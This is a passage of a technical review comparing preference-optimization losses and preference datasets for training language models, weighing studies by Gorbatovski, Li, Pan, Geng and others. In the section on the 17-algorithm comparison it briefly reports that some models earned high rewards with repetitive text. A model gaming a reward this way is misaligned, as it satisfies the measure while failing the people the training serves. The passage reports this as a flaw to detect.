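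Searching by name would not help much, because different methods share the same abbreviation. In Liu and colleagues' survey, CPO can stand for Contrastive, Chain of, or Controllable Preference Optimization. Three different methods are called SPO. GRPO is both the reinforcement learning algorithm and an unrelated variant of DPO that protects minority groups of annotators. ODPO means DPO with an offset in that survey and online DPO in Li's table.

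### Data papers since 2025

Research focused mainly on preference data has become easier to find since 2025. In May 2025, *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* introduced a tool for picking useful training examples and spotting unreliable labels without further human labelling. In August, *Decoding Alignment* surveyed what developers disclose about their alignment data. In September, *Clean First, Align Later* introduced a benchmark for methods that clean preference datasets, so that people can compare these methods as they already compared losses.

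Two such papers reached the main programmes of leading conferences. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies whether the quality of the chosen or the rejected answers matters more, and appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2025 rather than its datasets track. *When Data is the Algorithm*, a November 2025 preprint accepted at ICLR 2026, annotates and compares five open preference datasets, then combines parts of them into a new one.

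These examples don't establish a growth rate. Conferences accepted data papers before these, including PerpCorrect at NeurIPS in 2024. The closest evidence of a trend comes from Xiao and colleagues, who describe 13 datasets from 2024 and nine from 2025, a year they cover only in part. Some of that increase may come from updating the survey to include recent releases. *When Data is the Algorithm* still calls systematic comparisons of preference datasets scarce, because they take a lot of computation and detailed quality labels are lacking. Researchers are also still developing new losses, such as the topological losses of July 2026.

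### Work that leaves no paper

Some data work never becomes a paper. Xiao and colleagues credit several datasets only to a company or a Hugging Face user, apparently because no paper exists. One of these, from the company Zerolink, has 259,326 examples for training models to write database queries. A search of conference proceedings would miss it. Someone with a new loss has more reason to write a paper, because without one they have little to show except a few lines of code.

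Companies also leave much of their work unpublished. *When Data is the Algorithm* notes that most developers of frontier models do not disclose their preference pairs. Even relatively open developers reveal only part of what they did. Meta explained how it trained the reward models for Llama 2 on its own human preference data and public data, but *Decoding Alignment* found no related information in the follow-up work. Unpublished work could bias the count in either direction, since a company can keep a new algorithm secret as easily as a dataset.

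The biggest weakness of paper counts is that they give every paper the same weight. The survey by Xiao and colleagues lists a summarisation dataset with 522 rows and a Stack Exchange collection with 10.7 million as one dataset each. The labour behind datasets also varies widely. About 200 people in the United States rated the answers in the first HelpSteer, while more than 6,400 people contributed to HelpSteer3. Over 13,500 volunteers created OpenAssistant Conversations (2023), writing 161,443 messages in 35 languages and giving 461,292 quality ratings. Yet 25 of the survey's 39 datasets use labels from AI, which can be far cheaper than human labels.

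Trying out a loss can take very little computing or programming. Li made about 240 training runs, including five for each of 20 versions of DPO, in roughly 235 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 processors. Adding an algorithm to the framework requires only its loss function. The mathematics behind a loss may take months, and larger models take more computing to train. But a publication count can include a one-line change to DPO and the work of 13,500 volunteers as one paper each.

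## How much does the loss matter when the model and data stay fixed?

Paper counts cannot show whether the new losses work. That requires training many of them on the same model and data, tuning each one and comparing the results. Three large comparisons of this kind have appeared since 2025, though none fully meets that standard.

### Eight losses, each tuned separately

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, ran the most careful of the three. They compared eight losses of two types. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, which means that the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT are pointwise: they push the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down, each on its own. (Cal-DPO also has a pairwise term, but at the settings that worked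 best its pointwise terms push thousands of times as hard.)

Within each task, the team trained the same SFT model on the same pairs with each loss. They tried at least six values of β for each loss, usually with three or four learning rates, and kept the best result. The published versions of ORPO and ASFT have no β, so the team added one. The whole study took 651 GPU-days.

For the summarisation results in the table below, GPT-4o compared 500 Reddit post summaries from each model with reference summaries. The chat columns give length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for models trained on UltraFeedback, and the maths column gives the average score on six problem sets.

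| Loss | Type | Summaries, 3B model (%) | Chat, 3B model (%) | Chat, 8B model (%) | Maths, 14B model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | 35.6 | 5.0 | 10.3 | 24.0 |
| DPO | pairwise | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 32.8 |
| IPO | pairwise | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 30.8 |
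| NCA | pointwise | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 30.8 |

On summaries, seven of the eight losses won between 90% and 93% of comparisons. With 500 comparisons, each figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the ranking of those seven is unreliable. The 3B model's chat scores are just as close together.

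At 8B, the pairwise losses average 27.7% and the pointwise losses 22.6%, and the worst pairwise loss beats the best pointwise loss by more than 3 points. The same split appeared with Mistral 7B on AlpacaEval 2.0 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult queries. If the type of loss made no difference, the four pairwise losses would take the top four places only once in 70 times. At 8B, the four pairwise losses are within 1.4 points of one another, which is hardly more than the noise in the test.

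The best evidence comes from experiments that kept the method of scoring an answer and changed only whether the loss was pairwise or pointwise. ORPO, which is pairwise, and ASFT, which is pointwise, both score an answer by its odds, yet at 8B ORPO is 7.4 points ahead. Gorbatovski and colleagues also used AlphaPO's scoring method in both a pairwise and a pointwise loss. On maths at 14B the pairwise version reached 31.6% and the pointwise one 29.2%, although at 7B they were almost level. Changing the scoring method while keeping the type of loss made no consistent difference. DPO, which measures each answer against a reference model, and ORPO, which doesn't, both reached 32.8%.

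The tuning leaves some doubt about the comparison. At 8B, three of the four pointwise losses did best at the lowest learning rate tried, so a lower one might have helped them. DPO and IPO did best at the highest rate tried. Each setting also had only one training run. As a partial check, the team averaged the results of the top three settings for each loss, and every pairwise loss still scored higher than every pointwise one.

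Choosing β mattered more than choosing between tuned losses. With β fixed at 1, which amounts to using the preference term as published, ASFT won about 44% of the summary comparisons. Tuning β added 43.4 points for ASFT and 7.0 for ORPO on that task. Tuned DPO led tuned ASFT by 4 points, but comparing it with untuned ASFT would have shown a lead of 47. On chat at 8B, tuning β added 8.3 points to ASFT and 3.5 to ORPO.

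### Why the pairwise form might help

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to the general level of the scores for a prompt. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' scores, so adding 5 to both doesn't change the loss. A pointwise loss such as ASFT falls only as the chosen answer's score rises well above zero and the rejected answer's drops well below it.

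Suppose the chosen answer scores 3 and the rejected one scores 1, so the model already ranks them correctly. With β = 1, a pairwise loss with DPO's curve pushes the two scores apart with a gradient of magnitude 0.12 on each. ASFT pushes the chosen score up with a gradient of magnitude 0.05 and the rejected score down with one of 0.73. Most of ASFT's push therefore lowers the scores for this prompt as a whole, which doesn't improve the ranking.

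A model has limited capacity, and on this account pointwise losses use some of it for shifting levels instead of learning to rank harder pairs. If the task is easy, the model has enough capacity for both, and the two types of loss perform about equally. If the task is very hard, the model can do little of either, and the two types again perform about equally. Pointwise losses fall behind only on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

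The team tested this on a tiny network with 2,000 artificial prompts and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. When all prompts had the same general level, the network ranked the answers equally well with every loss. When half the prompts had a higher level, networks of intermediate size ranked answers better with pairwise losses, most clearly with three hidden units, but the gap disappeared with more than four. In the real 8B model, pairwise training also left larger differences in level between prompts, as the explanation implies, though the results for the 3B models were mixed.

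The explanation is plausible, but it can fit almost any results if researchers decide afterwards which tasks were easy and which were hard. A better test would check whether the gap on a single real task closes again as models grow. The largest model in the study has 14 billion parameters, and the gap on maths was clearer at that size than at 7 billion.

Other evidence weighs against a general advantage for pairwise losses. When Guo and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on HH-RLHF, trying several values of β for each method, two pointwise losses, NCA and KTO, clearly beat DPO. On Mistral 7B with UltraFeedback, DPO beat both on AlpacaEval 2.0 but did worse than both on MT-Bench. Gorbatovski and colleagues, by contrast, found that the pairwise losses did better on both tests with their 8B model. So the type of loss can matter after tuning, but which type does better seems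 to depend on the model, the data and the test.

### Seventeen algorithms and an unreliable judge

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) covered more methods, comparing 17 algorithms in over 3,500 runs on a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. The algorithms included DPO and some of its relatives, PPO, GRPO, and older reinforcement learning methods such as REINFORCE, which makes an answer more likely in proportion to its reward. Every algorithm had the same tuning budget of three values for each of three hyperparameters. A larger Gemma model then compared each tuned model's answers with those of the SFT model on 200 prompts.

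GRPO won 75% of these comparisons on summaries. DPO, IPO and a version of REINFORCE each won 69%, PPO won 58% and KTO won 57%. Deep Q-networks, a method best known for playing Atari games, won 35%. The order changed on the HH-RLHF dialogues, where DPO again won 69% but IPO won 51%.

These gaps look much larger than the ones between tuned losses in the 2026 study, but the judge was only about 70% accurate. If its mistakes are random, a model that is better on every prompt wins only 70% of the time, and a true difference of 10 points between two models shrinks to 4. Sampling 200 prompts adds a standard error of more than 3 points to each win rate. The comparison can therefore distinguish GRPO from deep Q-networks, but it cannot rank the top five.

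The tuning may also have missed the best settings. On summaries with a learned reward model, 12 of the 16 algorithms with listed settings did best at the lowest learning rate tried, so an even lower rate might have worked better. Spangher and colleagues first picked runs by their reward and by how closely their summaries matched the reference ones, and they warn that some models earned high rewards with repetitive text. One failed summary repeats the fragment "increa" over and over. IPO's drop on the dialogues could come from a badly chosen run as easily as from its loss.

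The data did not stay fixed either. Every method used the same prompts and reward model, but the reinforcement learning methods trained each model on answers it had just generated. The study's version of DPO also collected new preferences during training, which standard DPO does not do. It did best on summaries with a β of 0. In the standard formula, that value would make the loss constant and stop learning, so β must mean something else in the study's code. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about the version of DPO that most people use.

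### Does "no significant winner" mean no gain?

Li's study draws the boldest conclusion. Li used the OXRL framework to train models with DPO and 19 variants, running each variant five times on a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model generated its own preference pairs from GSM8K's training problems, and Li measured accuracy on the 1,319 test problems.

DPO averaged 49.8%. Eleven variants did better and eight did worse, with scores ranging from 53.9% for ORPO to 38.2% for SimPO. Hinge, which uses the same kind of curve as SLiC, scored 49.9%, almost the same as DPO.

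None of the eleven leads over plain DPO was statistically significant, but SimPO's deficit was. Li concludes that practitioners can safely use plain DPO because work on the loss brings negligible gains. The comparison draws on a study of image generators in which most variants of a popular method failed to beat the original.

Whether that conclusion follows depends on how large a gain the experiment could have detected. DPO's five runs had a standard deviation of 2.27 points. If a variant's runs vary as much, the difference between two averages of five has a standard error of 2.27 × √(2/5), or about 1.4 points. With 19 comparisons, the usual 5% threshold would produce about one false alarm, so Li divided the threshold by 19, giving 0.0026. With that threshold and so few runs, a difference has to be about 4.3 times its standard error, or roughly 6 points, to be significant.

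ORPO's 4.1-point lead was therefore too small to count as significant. If a variant were truly 4 points better than DPO, an experiment like this would detect the difference about one time in six. The true gain would have to be nearly 8 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Li states that the design has an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point gain, but with this spread and threshold the chance is about 1%.

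The results rule out very large gains from most of these variants at the settings used, but not gains of 2 or 3 points, which papers on new losses often report. IPO beat DPO by 2.6 points in the five-seed runs and by 3.2 points in another set with three seeds, where every IPO run beat every DPO run. This is some evidence of a real difference, though neither set of runs is conclusive.

A bug makes the spread hard to interpret. The code that shuffles the training examples used the same order whatever the seed, so runs that should have differed were exact copies. At 1.5B, DPO scored 51.18% with all three original seeds. After Li fixed the bug and retrained the main methods, DPO's average fell to 49.1%, and SimPO's fell from 43.4% to 38.7%.

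The problem seems to persist in the comparison of 20 variants. Li reports that 12 of them ended training with exactly the same loss for all five seeds, and attributes this to the same shuffling behaviour. Identical models should get identical scores, because the test always took the model's most probable next word. Yet each of the 20 variants has a spread in its scores, and the paper doesn't explain why. If this spread isn't the ordinary variation between training runs, the significance tests and the calculation above don't measure quite what they should.

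### Is model size really worth fifty times as much as the loss?

Li also ranks development choices by how much each affects the GSM8K score. Model size has the largest effect, at about 50 points, followed by the type of training (such as SFT, preference learning or reinforcement learning) at about 10, online rather than offline training at about 9, and the loss at about 1.

The first figure is weak evidence about the training methods in the study. Every run started from an Instruct version of Qwen 2.5, which its developers had already post-trained. Before further training, the 7B model scored 75.8% and the 0.5B model 19.6%, a gap of 56 points. After DPO they scored 83.9% and 34.0%, so DPO slightly narrowed a gap that was already there. Part of the gap may also come from the test, since the 7B model's prompts included eight worked examples before each question and the 0.5B model's included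 none. Starting from a stronger model is still good advice where possible, but for someone who already has a model, the relevant comparison is with how much post-training adds.

By that measure the loss looks much more important. At 7B, SimPO added 10.0 points, DPO 8.0, IPO 5.5 and KTO 4.4. The 5.6-point spread is small next to the effect of model size, but the best loss added more than twice as much as the worst. However, the new runs after the bug fix covered only the 1.5B and 3B models, so each loss in effect had a single run at 7B. The order also depends on the rule for finding the final number in each answer. With a looser rule, SimPO drops from first to last of the four, DPO leads with 85.0%, and the spread narrows to 4.0 points.

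The 1-point figure for the loss seems to come from the faulty runs. Li cites spreads among DPO, IPO and KTO of 0.7 points at 0.5B and 1.2 points at 1.5B, but in the corrected runs the spread at 1.5B is 3.2 points. The 1-point figure also excludes reinforcement learning, where the loss made a far larger difference in the same study. At 0.5B, standard GRPO scored 32.5%, while GSPO, a variant that works on whole answers rather than single tokens, scored 19.9%.

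The two middle places in the ranking reflect both the algorithm and the data. SFT used the correct solutions that come with GSM8K, preference learning used pairs of answers the model had written before training, and reinforcement learning used new answers written during training. Reinforcement learning beats DPO by 8.9 points at 1.5B, but these runs don't show how much of that gap is due to the new answers.

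As further evidence that algorithms play a small role, Li reports that at 1.5B parameters the gap between the best and worst of five methods was 19.3 points on GSM8K, but only 0.54 on MATH, a harder set of problems, and 0.47 on general reasoning tests. On the general tests, however, no trained model's average moved more than 0.3 points from the starting model's, and all losses will look the same on a test that training doesn't affect. The result does show that a gain on one set of school math problems may not carry over to other tests.

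### One beta for every loss

SimPO's poor result is the only significant one in the comparison of 20 variants, and it is probably due to the settings. Li used β = 0.1 and a margin γ of 0.5 for SimPO, and defends not tuning them by arguing that every variant ran with its published defaults. But *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) recommends a β between 2.0 and 2.5, at least 20 times Li's value, with γ between 0.5 and 1.5.

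DPO and SimPO need β on different scales, because DPO multiplies it by a difference in total log-probability and SimPO by a difference in average log-probability per token. For answers of 100 tokens the totals are 100 times the averages, so a β of 0.1 in DPO corresponds roughly to 10 in SimPO. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned both losses on maths with larger Qwen 2.5 models, the best β was 0.05 or 0.1 for DPO and 20 for SimPO, the highest value they tried. Setting β to 0.1 for every loss was therefore about right for DPO but about 200 times too low for SimPO.

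SimPO's push on a pair falls to half its maximum when the chosen answer's lead in average log-probability reaches γ/β. With β = 2 and γ = 1 this lead is 0.5, which means that a typical token of the chosen answer is about 1.6 times as probable as one of the rejected answer. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 the lead has to be 5, which makes a typical token about 150 times as probable. Hardly any pair reaches that lead, so the loss keeps pushing almost equally hard on every pair, including those the model already ranks correctly. The low β can't fully explain the result at 1.5B, since SimPO came first at 7B with the same settings and strict marking, but that result is no reason to think that SimPO is a bad loss.

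Unequal tuning can just as easily favour a new method. Meng and colleagues stressed that every method needs tuning, including DPO, and reported that SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2.0. The largest gain came from Mistral 7B, where SimPO scored 21.5%, DPO 15.1% and IPO 11.8%. But when Gorbatovski and colleagues later trained the same base model on the same two public datasets, with their own search over β and the learning rate, IPO came first on the same measure, ahead of SimPO.

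Researchers disagree about how sensitive SimPO is to its settings. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) recommends a β of 1.0 to 1.5 and reports that SimPO's results varied relatively little with its settings, while DPO's became less stable as β fell. *ξ-DPO* (2026) calls SimPO highly sensitive to β because raising it puts more weight on pairs that the model ranks wrongly and less on pairs it already separates well. The best value therefore depends on how far apart the answers in a particular dataset are.

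This would explain why good settings don't carry over from one experiment to another. Mahadik, Golebiowski and Salinas (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained several sizes of one model family with DPO on a dense grid of settings. The best learning rate changed with model size, and settings that suited one dataset didn't suit another. The loss on held-out pairs, an easy way to choose settings, predicted benchmark results poorly. The paper recommends tuning DPO anew for each model, dataset and test. A fair comparison has to do this for every loss, which is far more work than downloading a recipe and changing only the loss.

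Papers on new losses can still tune the new method more than the methods it is compared with, and train each with only one seed. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests a new variant at twelve combinations of learning rate and training length, but the related methods keep their own settings and a single training length. All the comparisons use one seed. In one, DPO with a fixed margin beats plain DPO 52.2% of the time on 224 prompts, with a confidence interval from 46% to 59%. The interval doesn't include the variation between training runs, so the real uncertainty is larger.

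### Which choices survive a fair comparison

The choice among tuned pairwise losses seems to matter little for quality. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO differ in the shape of their curves, whether they use a reference model, and whether they correct for length. Papers have presented each of these changes as an improvement, but the four losses performed almost equally well on the 8B model.

The advantage of pairwise over pointwise losses has better support. It appeared in two families of models on chat and in a third on maths, and it reached about 5 points on chat at 8B. With the 3B models, pairwise losses led by an average of 1.4 points on Arena-Hard, but there was no clear difference on summaries or MT-Bench. On Pythia, pointwise losses did better. A developer with paired data and no time to test alternatives has some reason to choose a pairwise loss, though it may not help in every setting.

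In Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments, running SFT as a separate stage, which is also an algorithmic choice, made a bigger difference than switching between any two tuned losses. An 8B model trained on UltraFeedback with ORPO in its published one-stage form scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Doing SFT first and then using only ORPO's preference term raised the score to 24.1%, about the same as DPO's 23.4%. Keeping the SFT term in the second stage lowered it to 13.4%.

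None of this shows that data matters more than the loss. Li recommends investing in better data instead of new losses, but never changed the data for any preference loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues varied the amount of SFT data but kept the preference pairs fixed. They found that about 10% of their 208,000 dialogues was enough for every loss to reach at least 95% of the score it reached with all of them.

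## How much does the data matter when the loss stays fixed?

The reverse experiment keeps DPO and its settings fixed and changes the preference pairs. *When Data is the Algorithm* compares five open datasets this way. TuluDPO is the large general collection made for the Tülu 3 models. The ORPO mix has about 40,000 general pairs and shares its name with the ORPO loss, but was used here with DPO. UltraFeedback and HelpSteer focus on helpfulness, and Code-Preference-Pairs contains only programming tasks.

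The table gives the average score on 14 benchmarks for three of the eight models in the study. UltraMix, in the last row, is a new mixture that the same team filtered from the other five.

| Preference data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | SmolLM3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 50.1 | 56.6 | 46.6 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 | 50.9 |
| ORPO mix | 52.1 | 58.5 | 45.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 | 49.6 |
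| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 | 46.5 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 | 45.9 |
| UltraMix | 56.0 | 62.1 | 52.0 |

On Llama, the best of the five original datasets raised the average score by 3.9 points and the worst by 0.1. On SmolLM3, three of the five made the model slightly worse. Some individual scores changed more than the averages. Code-Preference-Pairs raised Llama's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 57.9% to 70.7%, but lowered its score on the science questions of ARC-Challenge from 55.0% to 45.1%.

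The choice of dataset matters here, but the comparison doesn't separate data quality from quantity. TuluDPO has roughly 270,000 pairs, almost seven times as many as the ORPO mix. If every run makes the same number of passes over its data, training on TuluDPO also involves far more updates. Using identical settings can also put some datasets at a disadvantage, just as using a single β did with some losses.

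### The faulty scores in UltraFeedback

Many of the labels in these datasets are doubtful. *When Data is the Algorithm* used a separate reward model to score both answers in every pair. In four of the five datasets, the chosen answer scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs. The remaining pairs are not all mislabeled, since reward models make mistakes and people often disagree about which answer is better. Agreement was higher in the fifth dataset, Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because a syntax error or a missing feature is easier to spot than a slightly less helpful explanation.

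Argilla, a company that makes software for inspecting and labelling data, discovered outright errors in UltraFeedback in late 2023, soon after the release of Zephyr. Its staff sorted the examples by the score of the chosen answer and read the highest-scoring ones. Some of these answers were plainly bad, and GPT-4 had criticized them harshly, yet their overall scores were very high, usually the maximum of 10. Argilla found hundreds of such cases and later determined that the problem affected about 2,000 examples. It reported the bug and told the Hugging Face team that had trained Zephyr.

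Instead of waiting for corrected scores, Argilla ignored the overall score and ranked the answers by the average of GPT-4's ratings for separate qualities, such as honesty and instruction-following. On 1 December 2023 it released Notus 7B, trained with Zephyr's DPO recipe on the new labels. According to Argilla's *Introducing Notus*, the model beat Zephyr on AlpacaEval and on a collection of academic tests, and almost matched it on MT-Bench.

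Most of the change behind this gain came from a new definition of the better answer, not from fixing the bug. The new ranking changed the chosen answer in about half of all cases, while the bug affected 2,000 examples, at most about 3% of UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts. Argilla left open which ranking would work better once the faulty scores were fixed. Changing about half of the chosen answers hardly affected MT-Bench scores, possibly because the top two of four answers are often about equally good, so swapping them changes little.

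Even a label without errors depends on how the ratings behind it were combined. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately, but the version that most people train on merges these ratings into one label per prompt. A loss that receives only the merged label can't recover the separate ratings. In 2026, *Helpful or Safe?* re-scored 500 UltraFeedback items to test whether the merged label reflects a general notion of quality or one particular compromise between helpfulness and safety.

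### How filtering produced UltraMix

Filtering is the obvious response to doubtful labels. For the first version of UltraMix, the team used these rules:

1. Keep only prompts that a language model rated "good" or "excellent", and drop the very easy ones.
2. Keep a pair only if the reward model agrees with its label.
3. Drop the quarter of each general dataset whose chosen answers have the lowest rewards. From Code-Preference-Pairs, keep only the top fifth.
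4. Remove duplicates, because TuluDPO already contains much of UltraFeedback.

The filters left 170,000 pairs. Llama averaged only 0.2 points higher when trained on these than with TuluDPO. It did better on truthfulness but worse on programming, advanced maths and instruction-following. The team concluded that the filters had removed too many useful examples of these tasks.

They then added 17,000 maths and programming pairs, which raised Llama's average from 54.2 to 55.4. Another 3,000 pairs, whose prompts were information or reasoning requests of only average quality, raised it to 56.0. The final UltraMix has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO. It beat TuluDPO on all eight models, by 1.1 to 2.5 points.

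Every model improved, so lucky seeds are unlikely to explain the gain. But the team chose the additions after seeing which benchmarks had lagged, then tested the new mixture on the same benchmarks, which favours the final version. The reported make-up of the mixture is also hard to reconcile with these steps. The share of information requests rises from 33.4% of 187,000 pairs to 38.7% of 190,000, an increase of about 11,000 pairs, though the last step added only 3,000. It is therefore unclear what produced the final gain. There is stronger evidence that strict quality filters achieved little by themselves.

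### Curating 40 million pairs

Developers have also curated pairs for training reward models, on a much larger scale. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. They kept 26 million and trained eight reward models on them with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

In their first stage, people checked a small set of pairs under a strict procedure. Language models then labelled more pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in their prompts as examples. The team trained a reward model on the labelled pairs, looked for new pairs resembling the ones the model got wrong, and repeated the cycle eight times, collecting about a million pairs. In the second stage, the team decided which of the remaining tens of millions of labels to trust without human checks, using the language models together with one reward model from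 the first stage and another trained only on human-checked pairs.

The team tested the models on seven benchmarks, which mostly measure how often a reward model picks the better answer. The best model trained on the 26 million pairs, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8. Its predecessor of the same size scored 69.1, and the best earlier open model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, scored 73.8.

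This improvement didn't come from quantity alone. In a test on an early version of the dataset, a reward model trained with 12 million additional uncurated pairs did no better than the one trained on the small starting set. About 290,000 curated pairs were enough to beat the 70-billion-parameter model.

The kind of curation mattered a great deal. In the first cycle, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points, which Liu and colleagues regard as possibly just noise. Showing the language models human-checked examples added 0.9 points to that, while filtering by people added 2.3 points over the starting set. A further experiment varied how people worked:

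| What the labellers had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels (starting set only) | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also notes on the task and on what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also the full procedure, with search engines and other tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Each group of labels covered a different part of the data, and these parts could differ by up to 0.6 points before the experiment began, so the 0.4-point gain from quick human labels is too small to mean much. The 3.2-point gain, which came from giving the same people more information and better tools, is much more convincing. Readers can tell little about the quality of a "human-labelled" dataset unless they also know how the people worked.

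Many of the discarded labels were apparently backwards. When the team reversed labels in the discarded pool and added those pairs to the training data, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

Liu and colleagues also looked at reward models that other groups had built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The versions with modified losses all had lower average scores than the original Skywork model. The researchers caution that this may not hold for other models. A better score for a reward model also doesn't guarantee a better assistant. Their survey of 31 open reward models found that raising the score on the standard test, RewardBench, from about 80 to over 90 did not reliably improve results on other tests.

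### Does the chosen answer matter most?

Even among correctly labeled preference pairs, some can teach a model more than others. Pan and colleagues started from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after SFT. They assembled five answers to each of about 42,000 UltraFeedback prompts and ranked the answers with a reward model. They then ran DPO on different combinations of chosen and rejected answers, using three seeds per combination.

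| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | 12.7 | 76.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 80.4 |
| Best | Second best | 33.6 | 79.0 |
| Second best | Worst | 30.9 | 79.5 |
| Third best | Worst | 26.7 | 78.6 |
| Fourth best | Worst | 25.8 | 79.3 |

Using the fourth-best answer instead of the best as the chosen one lowered the AlpacaEval 2.0 score by 10.7 points, while using the second-best answer instead of the worst as the rejected one lowered it by only 2.9. Neither change made much difference on GSM8K.

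In the first comparison, lowering the quality of the chosen answers also narrowed their gap from the rejected ones, so Pan and colleagues built further datasets to separate the two effects. Better chosen answers raised the AlpacaEval score from 24.3% to 33.0% among pairs with a gap of about 3.5 on the reward model's scale, and from 21.3% to 28.4% among pairs with a gap of about 1.4. When the chosen answers stayed the same, the gap had little effect. Widening it from 1.9 to 3.5 in one dataset added 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 in another added 0.8.

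They also worked out which model minimises the DPO loss. If the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt are independent draws from two distributions, the best model is:

p(y) = p_ref(y) · (p_chosen(y)/p_rejected(y))^(1/β) / Z

Here p_chosen(y) is the probability of answer y among the chosen answers, p_rejected(y) is the same for the rejected ones, and Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. If β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, p_ref and p_rejected cancel. The trained model then reproduces the chosen answers, so it can't become better than they are.

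When the chosen answers stay fixed during training and the model keeps writing new rejected ones, DPO with a small β does almost the same as SFT on the chosen answers. In the experiment, this form of DPO scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, and SFT on the same chosen answers scored 35.8%.

Rejected answers look more important in another of their experiments, which suggests that where these answers come from may matter more than how bad they are. When the researchers mixed in 10% of on-policy data, with rejected answers from the model itself, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, a larger gain than any change in the quality of the rejected answers produced. The same step added only 1.9 points when the chosen answers were poor.

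*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) goes further and calls the choice of rejected answer critical. It compares 21 ways of building pairs from many answers to the same prompt, and recommends a rejected answer whose reward is two standard deviations below the prompt's average. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results above, because Pan and colleagues may never have tested rejected answers bad enough for the choice to matter. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the worst of five answers is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean.

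### Learning from weak answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can learn from answers worse than its own, which suggests that the chosen answers do not set a ceiling. They argue that the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected answers (the delta) can teach a model even when both are weak.

In a toy experiment, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters started with an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After SFT on answers with three headings, it used 4.4. After DPO on pairs that preferred an answer with three headings to one with two, it used 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. When the team reversed the labels, the number fell to 1.1, and when both answers had three headings, it stayed about the same. The original pairs had trained the model to use more headings without setting a limit, and it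 went far beyond any example.

They then tried this on the same Tülu 3 model that Pan and colleagues used. They took the prompts from its preference data and had one small model write every chosen answer and an even smaller one write every rejected answer. No stronger model judged the answers. The average below covers 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data | GSM8K (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 76.0 | 57.2 |
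| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 81.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 79.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 83.4 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own pairs | 84.2 | 63.0 |

Tülu 3 used models with around 70 billion parameters to write answers and spent about $10,000 on having GPT-4o judge them. Training on pairs of answers from two small Qwen models worked just as well on average. Olmo 3 later used the same approach.

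The Llama pair is the most prominent example. SFT on the 3-billion-parameter model's answers lowered the student's GSM8K score, while DPO raised it by 5.5 points. But the 3-billion-parameter model itself scores 75.7% on GSM8K, about the same as the student. The smaller Qwen pair is a harder test because its two models score only 66.2% and 39.2%, yet the student still improved from 76.0% to 79.8%.

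One teacher, the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, was better than its student on the MATH benchmark, scoring 41.6% against 31.2%. MATH accounts for about two-fifths of the gain from that pair, so some of the improvement may be ordinary learning from a better teacher. GSM8K is better evidence for the hypothesis because the teacher was clearly worse on it.

Geng and colleagues prove that this kind of learning is possible in logistic regression, a far simpler kind of model. Each model there is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the true one. Suppose the cosine of that angle is 0.3 for the better teacher and 0.1 for the worse one. Both are poor guides, but subtracting the second direction from the first leaves a direction that points partly towards the truth, since 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. With a as the cosine for the student, the useful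 part of the signal is:

(0.3 − 0.1) · (1 − a²)

It shrinks as the student improves but does not depend on whether the teachers are better than the student. The teachers' mistakes add noise. In a high-dimensional space, these mistakes are nearly always at right angles to the student's own, so they seldom make the student's mistakes worse. But if training goes on too long, the student starts to learn the teachers' mistakes.

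### Can both findings be right?

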